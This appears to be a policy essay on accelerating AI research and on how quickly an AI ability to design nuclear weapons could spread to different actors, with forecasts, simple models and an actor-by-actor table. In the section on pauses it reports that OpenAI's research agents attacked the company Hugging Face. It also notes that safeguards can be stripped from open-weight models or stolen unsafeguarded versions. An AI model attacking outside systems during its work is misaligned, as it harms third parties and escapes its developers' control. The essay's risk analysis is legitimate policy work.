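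METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models did not cause the speed-up. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's very uncertain estimate that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the speed-up.

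Including the unreleased models makes it much less plausible that Claude Mythos Preview was a one-off step and that the pace otherwise stayed the same. Someone could argue this from the public models alone, as Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic's published estimates had also been rising, from at least 1.5 times the earlier pace in one model's system card to 1.7 times in another's, though neither was a doubling.

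The doubling warrants caution. METR thinks the index may overstate the real improvement because its tests have answers that are easy to check. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make recent progress look faster by comparison. Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defends the redactions, arguing that revealing what drives the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster. That is a reasonable concern, but the redactions leave outsiders relying on METR's judgement. METR takes no payment from AI companies, though they do give it access to their models.

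Anthropic's employees reported far larger gains than the company as a whole achieved. In informal polls they estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR regarded these answers as very weak evidence, but even accurate answers would be compatible with a doubling for the company. If AI speeds up a share f of the work by a factor s and leaves the rest unchanged, the overall speed-up S is

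S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If s is 12, AI has to do about 55 per cent of the work to double the overall pace. Even if AI did that 55 per cent instantly, the overall speed-up would rise only to 2.2 times, because people would still do the other 45 per cent at the old speed. Anthropic has already met this problem. Human review of code became the constraint there once Claude was writing so much of it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. For a tenfold speed-up, AI would have to take over at least nine-tenths of the work.

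METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months. But it is not confident in this conclusion, and its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation.

Anthropic's own warning system may have reacted late. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but thinks those models may plausibly have already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI-driven research. The review appeared in November, nearly four months later, which is almost one doubling at the middle rate in the table. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic report for overlooking the chance that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. A warning system that triggers only at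 full automation would miss the acceleration already happening.

### Is the feedback loop strong enough to sustain itself?

A doubling of pace need not lead to an ever-faster spiral. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, try to work out when it would. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI progress would keep speeding up even with no growth in human staff, computing power or other outside inputs. In their basic model this happens when

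r × e × c > 1

Here r is the return to research, or how fast training methods become more efficient relative to how fast research effort grows. The variable e is the proportional rise in research effort from one extra point on the Epoch index, and c measures how much the index rises as methods become more efficient.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that research effort and the efficiency of training methods have both roughly tripled each year, so r is about 1. They take c to be 6.5, so tripling efficiency raises the index by about seven points. The loop then sustains itself if each point raises research productivity by at least 15 per cent, because seven such increases come close to the tripling of effort that the next round requires. They roughly estimate that each point has raised productivity by 9 per cent since coding agents arrived. Seven increases of that size would multiply productivity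 by only about 1.8, so the loop would not sustain itself, though they think it is getting stronger.

The threshold depends heavily on uncertain inputs. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that efficiency improves tenfold a year. With that figure and all else unchanged, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold about 7 per cent, below today's 9 per cent. If research effort is growing faster than they assume, the threshold would be higher. This is also quite possible, because OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing used for internal AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

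A loop below the threshold can still have a large effect. The estimates of 9 and 15 per cent imply a strength of about 0.6, which means that each improvement leads to a further 0.6 of an improvement, then another 0.36, and so on, for a total of 2.5 times the original. At a strength of 0.9, the total would be ten times the original. METR's doubling is therefore compatible with a loop that stays below the threshold, and a one-off benefit from better tools could also produce that doubling for a while.

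The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks the loop is much weaker. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he calculates that it would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. That implies a strength of 0.1 to 0.2, which would add only about 11 to 25 per cent to progress. METR's later findings make such a weak loop harder to believe, unless much of the doubling is temporary or specific to tasks that are easy to check. Naam acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same. The higher estimate isn't entirely separate from METR's work, since Cunningham and one of his co-authors work there.

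Cunningham and colleagues' distinction between narrow and broad capabilities matters for weapon design because AI could become extremely good at improving its own training methods without improving as quickly at other work. This is plausible because a developer can immediately measure whether a new method makes training cheaper, whereas weapon design has no such quick check. Even if acceleration in AI research became self-sustaining, AI might therefore improve more slowly at weapon design than at AI research.

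The separation is unlikely to be complete. Mythos Preview became good at attacking software through general training, and Cunningham and colleagues accept that progress on narrow tasks may eventually spread to tasks that are harder to check. They also expect "growth spurts", in which AI quickly improves one part of the training process until another part holds it back. A program that runs at half its maximum efficiency, for example, can at most double its speed. A spurt could last long enough to produce a surprising model even if the loop later weakened.

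### What a pause would buy

Developers slowed down at times in 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes its response after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet tools in its research systems until it had added security controls. In August it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for the latest models it intended to release, and put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. It restarted that run on 28 August, according to its later post *Path to Astra*.

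A two-week pause delays a capability by at most two weeks, whereas lengthening the doubling time from four months to five would add more than eight months to the 34 months in the table. A sustained slowdown would therefore give governments far more warning than an occasional short pause.

The number of developers matters too. If one company leads by two months and pauses for six, its rivals overtake it and the pause delays progress by only about two months. In June, Anthropic called for a verifiable way for several developers in different countries to slow down or pause together, arguing that a pause by one of them would mainly change who was ahead. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the whole industry to slow its improvement of models. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI backed him, but President Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, did not. KSL's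 *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* notes that Amodei made his appeal while METR was measuring his own company's acceleration.

Companies also have to know when to slow down. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed the release in August because, after testing, it could not rule out that the model had "critical" hacking ability, the level at which its safety framework requires stronger safeguards during development. The framework no longer tracks nuclear capability in that way, so a similar improvement in weapon design might not lead to a pause.

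Holding a model back gives its developer time to test it, but can also make the next public release a larger jump in capability, since the developer may keep improving the model in the meantime.

### Why enrichment would not keep pace with thought

Faster research would not speed up the rest of a weapons programme as much. The invented nine-year programme spent eight years obtaining material. Suppose three of those years went on planning, calculation and finding faults, and five on making equipment, building the plant and running it. An AI system that did the intellectual work ten times faster would cut the eight years to 5.3, and one that did it instantly would cut them to five.

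Better thinking can't easily shorten the five years, because suppliers have to deliver equipment and crews have to install it. Once a plant is running, its size limits how much material it can produce in a year, even if it is managed well. Building the weapon also takes time, because a workshop has to make and inspect each part. AI might reduce a state's need for experiments, but it can't make a month-long experiment finish in a day.

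Better advice could also reduce the time spent on physical work by preventing failures. If each attempt at a difficult stage takes a year and succeeds one time in three, the stage takes three years on average. Raising the chance of success to two in three cuts the average to 18 months without making any machine run faster. How many failures AI could prevent depends partly on whether a model can diagnose faults from inexperienced workers' descriptions.

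Forethought's work suggests that even the five years could shrink. Forethought argues that an intelligence explosion could lead to an industrial explosion. AI would first direct human workers more productively and then design robots, which could build factories that made more robots. The time needed to build a plant today depends on today's workforce and machinery, and a much larger automated workforce could presumably build one sooner. The Manhattan Project gives this some support, because it showed that a country willing to spend enough could build several huge plants within about three years.

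But an industrial explosion would probably lag behind a sudden jump in design capability. The first robot factories would need mines, power stations and machine tools, which people would have to build at roughly today's speed. The factories would also probably appear first in countries with large AI industries, such as the United States and China, which already have nuclear weapons. A poorer state under sanctions would have to import robots or build its own, and other governments could see much of that happening. So for at least some years, AI could speed up weapon design far more than the production of fissile material. Slow production of material would offer little protection against a threshold state, which can already make it.

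### Has anyone put a probability on it?

No well-known forecast gives the probability that AI will enable a new state or group to build a nuclear weapon. Allison and Herzog's model comes closest, but its percentages depend on assumed growth rates and refer to undetected attempts, not finished weapons.

Forecasts of automated AI research are easier to find. Jack Clark, another co-founder of Anthropic, thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system will be able to create its own successor without human involvement. Forecasting proliferation would still require separate estimates for weapon design, access, material and construction.

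Recent experience should make forecasters modest even about the pace of AI research. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR's range starts at 1.3.

Nuclear forecasts would be even harder to check. A forecaster who predicts a mathematics score can check it when the next model appears, but one who predicted that AI would be able to design a bomb by 2028 might never learn whether that was right, because governments keep the relevant tests secret. A new nuclear explosion would be difficult to hide, but the state responsible would have little reason to reveal whether AI had helped.

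## Would everyone gain the capability at the same time?

If an AI model suddenly became able to design a nuclear weapon, hardly anyone could use it at first. A new ability normally appears in a model that only the developer's staff can use. The developer then gives access to selected customers, and later to the public. Rival companies catch up, and before long one of them releases an open-weight model with similar abilities. Eventually a model with these abilities runs on hardware people can keep at home. The sequence may take only a year or so. The people and governments that gain access along the way have very different prospects of building a bomb.

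### Who gets to use a new model first?

Claude Mythos Preview stopped partway through this sequence. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, the company spent 24 hours checking that an early version was unlikely to damage its internal systems, then opened it to staff on 24 February. Six weeks later it announced that it was giving access to organisations that maintain important software, on condition that they used the model only for cybersecurity. It wanted defenders to benefit from the model's skills first. Anthropic's safety policy did not require this restriction, so a rival with an equally capable model could have decided differently.

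When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, it said access would begin with a limited set of organisations and reach paying ChatGPT users within days. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests. OpenAI therefore relies on safeguards that work in conversations with a huge number of strangers, while Anthropic relies on choosing trustworthy partners. Both companies knew what to restrict because they could test hacking skills. A company that hadn't tested its model's weapon design skills would have no reason to restrict those skills.

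Even after a general release, a government working secretly on a bomb has good reason to avoid a model that runs on a foreign company's computers, because the company could examine the conversations. The government could avoid that risk by running an open-weight model on its own computers. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* warns that once a capable model runs on local hardware, nobody can detect its misuse for weapons or enforce its safeguards. The article is about non-state groups, but the privacy would be at least as useful to a threshold state. Users can also remove the safeguards on open-weight models, and developers can't recall copies already downloaded.

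### How far behind are open-weight models?

Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or eight points, on Epoch AI's capabilities index. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated the gap at three months, or seven points.

These delays measure how long ago closed models were as good as today's open ones, not how long today's closed models will keep their lead. If open models improve at 14 points a year, the frontier's recent rate, they will need about seven months to gain eight points.

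In computer security, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the delay at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models from four months earlier. On "The Last Ones", the 32-step simulated attack, it got about as far as a closed model from nearly seven months earlier. V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks and did worse on the long attack.

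If open models fall further behind on long projects, the delay for weapon design might also be longer. But AISI treats its results on simulated attacks as weaker evidence, because it has few of them and can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or persistence. AISI also warns that its results don't show anything about other capabilities. They don't even show how soon open models will match the jump in hacking skill that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

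Other measurements are similar. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an October estimate that the delay in computer security is six to seven months, based on Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3. It also gives a delay of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of IKEA furniture assembly. This is perhaps the closest of these tests to giving advice in a workshop, though furniture assembly tolerates mistakes. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. That is compatible with AISI's finding, because models are improving so quickly that a delay of a few months means a large difference in capability.

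Nobody has published a comparable delay for nuclear weapon design. It could be short if the ability comes from general physics and engineering, which every developer wants its models to learn. It could be longer if the ability depends on very long training that only a few companies can afford. The NNSA might not be able to measure the delay in time, since a foreign developer has no obligation to submit its model before release.

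### Cheaper for everyone, better for the leaders

Open-weight developers can catch up partly because training a model to a given standard keeps getting cheaper. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, give the example of a program that classifies images with 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test. Training one cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. They describe the link between money and performance as

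p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here, i is the money a developer spends on computing, f_h converts it into calculations, and f_a converts the calculations into performance, p. Better chips improve f_h and better algorithms improve f_a. The performance per dollar of AI chips has doubled about every two years, and better algorithms have halved the number of calculations needed for this image test about every nine months. Together these rates cut the cost about 3.6-fold a year, close to the 3.8-fold a year implied by the drop from $1,000 to $5.

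Pilz and colleagues distinguish an access effect, in which a given level of performance costs less over time and so more people can afford it, from a performance effect, in which a given amount of money buys better performance. The biggest spenders therefore tend to discover a new ability first, followed by medium-sized companies and then individuals. By the time individuals have it, the biggest spenders have moved on to something better. The biggest spenders have also been increasing their budgets faster than everyone else, which widens their lead.

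How much that lead matters depends on the task. Suppose a leading developer stays eight index points ahead of its followers, both improve by 14 points a year, and success on some task follows the item response formula used earlier, with a sharpness of 0.3. When the leader's model succeeds half the time, the followers' models succeed about 8 per cent of the time. A year later the figures are 98.5 and 86 per cent. After another year both are above 99 per cent, so the eight-point lead makes almost no difference on this task.

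Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, prove a general version of this. Suppose a leader's effective computing power grows by a factor b each year and a follower's by a smaller factor a, both starting from C₀. If P is a measure of performance that never decreases with computing power and has an upper limit, then

P(bᵗC₀) − P(aᵗC₀) → 0 as t → ∞

Followers eventually catch up on success rates, which can't exceed 100 per cent, but a leader can stay ahead for good on the length of task its model can complete, which has no obvious limit. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson had argued more broadly in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) that the leaders' advantage would fade. In the newer paper, which they also co-wrote, whether it fades depends on what people value.

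For a government that wants any working bomb, a better model adds little once an existing one can reliably produce a sound first-generation design. Refining a modern arsenal has no clear end point, so countries with the best models might keep an advantage there. However, the mathematics describes the long run and doesn't show how long catching up takes, so it is little help to an official who wants to know about next year.

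### How quickly do prices fall?

The cost of using a model matters as well as the cost of training one, and estimates of how fast the cost of use falls vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of a given level of performance drops five- to tenfold a year overall, and almost 32-fold for higher-performance models. Cottier and colleagues had reported an upper bound of 1,000-fold a year. If a project needed $1 million of computing when it first became possible, two years later it would cost $40,000 at the fivefold rate, about $1,000 at the 32-fold rate and $1 at the 1,000-fold rate.

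Much of the disagreement arises because researchers compare different models and tasks. AISI compared pairs of models on tasks that both models always solved. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task, while a comparable closed model from four months earlier cost $15.17. V4-Pro cost $0.28, while a closed model from five months earlier cost $12.50. If those rates continued for a year, prices would fall 15-fold based on the first pair and about 9,000-fold based on the second. Neither projection is very reliable, since each rests on two advertised prices, but the gap between them shows how much an analyst's conclusion could depend on the choice of pair.

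*The Price of Progress* finds that reaching the best performance available at any time takes ever higher spending, and that some apparent progress on tests comes from using more expensive models. A new capability may therefore be expensive to use at first. For example, Epoch needed more than $220,000 of computing to get five solutions to Erdős problems.

If the model were expensive to use at first, the price would stop most individuals but almost no governments, since even a large computing bill is small next to the cost of a plutonium plant. The people who gained access as prices fell would therefore mostly be individuals, few of whom have any prospect of obtaining fissile material.

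### What could governments do in a few months?

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, who works on AI policy, uses "adaptation buffer" to mean the time between the best models gaining an ability and widely available models gaining it. Governments can prepare during this time because they know what dangerous users will soon be able to do. Toner argues against proposals to keep dangerous models out of terrorists' hands indefinitely by tracking chips, guarding models' parameters and adding safeguards. She thinks these measures could delay the spread of an ability, but that trying to prevent it for good would be ineffective and harm freedom.

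Her reason is that a policy can target the most advanced models or a fixed level of ability. A government that wants to monitor those models can watch a few enormous computing centres. But if it is worried about one skill, it has to watch more and more computers as the skill takes less computing power. Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking in the same way. Inspectors would start with enrichment plants and end up suspecting anyone with a large enough plot of land, because soil naturally contains traces of uranium.

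The nuclear case is unusual because uranium hasn't become easier to use in the same way. An AI's ability to design weapons would be a fixed skill of the kind Toner describes, so it would spread, but the material would remain as scarce as before. In an essay on government intervention in AI, the Knight First Amendment Institute notes that nuclear control has taken inspectors, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. Governments already have that system, which they couldn't build in four months.

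The preparation time comes in two parts. If F is the warning before any model has the ability, and L is the delay between the first model that has it and wide availability, then

buffer = F + L

A sudden jump removes most of F because nobody sees the ability coming. It doesn't necessarily affect L, so governments might still have several months if the delay resembled those in other fields. Toner also raises the possibility of a new technique that makes models already in circulation much more capable, which would bring L close to zero as well. Supporting software made a large difference to Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score, which suggests this could happen.

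Governments can't use all of the time between one developer reaching the capability and others matching it. Suppose a developer's tests reveal design capability in January and an open-weight model matches it in August. If the developer takes a month to confirm the result and the government takes another two to agree on a response, four months remain. Governments could probably use those months to increase security at the most sensitive sites, check inventories and focus intelligence work on threshold states. Allies could also offer a worried threshold state some reassurance. But governments would have little chance of negotiating a new treaty or replacing every civilian facility that uses weapons-usable material.

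Warning other countries would also be risky. A government that learned of the danger would want every country with fissile material to secure that material better, but the more countries it told, the sooner would-be proliferators would hear that the model existed. It could reduce this risk by asking for better security without explaining why.

Pilz and colleagues call the same interval a critical period and recommend that developers share information with governments during it. They also suggest tighter control of the physical items an attacker needs. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) also argues for reducing the harm a widespread capability can do, because limiting its spread gets harder as the number of developers grows.

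In computer security, this kind of adaptation can help attackers. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for about $1,000 each. Moving plutonium to a safer building doesn't help thieves in this way. Nuclear security measures also work whether or not AI can design a weapon, so governments can improve them without waiting for a warning.

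### If someone steals the model

All these delays depend on developers keeping control of their best models. Pilz and colleagues warn that competitors, states or major terrorist groups might break into a leading company and steal a model's parameters. The thief would have the model immediately, while everyone else still had to wait. A state that stole one for a weapons programme would have strong reason to keep the theft secret.

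Theft could give a proliferator access to a model before the developer's chosen customers get it. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company gave it to partners, so someone who had stolen it in early March would have had it about a month before the partners did. Developers also keep versions without safeguards for testing, and if the thief took one of those, refusals would offer no protection.

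Outsiders can't easily judge how likely a theft is, because companies don't publish details of their security. A thief would also need suitable computers and people to run a very large model, which is easier for a state than for an armed group. Many of the countries with the most capable hackers already have nuclear weapons, so a first-generation design would be of little use to them. Theft would matter most for proliferation if the thief were a threshold state, or another government that passed the model on to one. If a developer discovered such a theft, governments would have to assume that the buffer had already ended for at least one country.

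### The same model in different hands

The table shows what would change for different actors if a model that could design a nuclear weapon became available to everyone on the same day, assuming the model's design is sound.

| Actor | Main remaining obstacle | Effect of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | Fissile material and almost everything else | Negligible |
| Armed group without material | Fissile material | Little, unless it obtains some |
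| Armed group with enough stolen material | Building the device in hiding | Possibly decisive |
| State without material | Producing or buying material | Usually little, since it can design while it builds its plants |
| Threshold state without a design team | Manufacture and a political decision | Large, potentially years of work |
| Threshold state with a finished design | Manufacture and a political decision | Little, apart from checking for errors |
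| Nuclear-armed state | None for a basic weapon | Little for basic designs, perhaps more for upgrades |

No armed group is known to have enough stolen material, so in practice a threshold state that lacks weapon designers would gain the most. The more familiar fear, that millions of people could use a chatbot to design a bomb, applies mainly to the first row of the table.

Access could also change how governments treat one another. Foreign intelligence services might learn if a threshold state hired a team of weapons physicists, but they would find it much harder to tell whether a few of its scientists had used an open-weight model on a private computer. Its neighbours might then assume that it already had a design, and so plan for a shorter warning time. They could start weapons programmes of their own or attack its nuclear facilities sooner, even if its scientists had never used the model.

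Wide access is a more direct danger with biological weapons than with nuclear weapons, because many more people could obtain the starting materials. A rough calculation with invented numbers illustrates the difference. Suppose ten million people have a capable model and one in a million of them, or ten people, would use it for mass murder. If each has a one in 10,000 chance of obtaining enough fissile material and a 30 per cent chance of then building a weapon, the expected number of nuclear weapons is 0.0003. If each instead has a 50 per cent chance of obtaining the materials for a biological weapon and a 2 per cent chance of then succeeding in the laboratory, the expected number of biological weapons is 0.1, more than 300 times as many.

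If only 10,000 people could use the model, and they were no more or less dangerous than the rest, both numbers would fall a thousandfold. In the biological case, the expected number would fall from 0.1 to 0.0001, a large reduction in danger, but in the nuclear case it was already tiny. A few months of restricted access could therefore help much more against biological weapons than against nuclear ones, as long as laboratories, suppliers and health services used the time to prepare. The calculation leaves out threshold states, which aren't a random sample of a model's users and would need only a single copy in a government laboratory.
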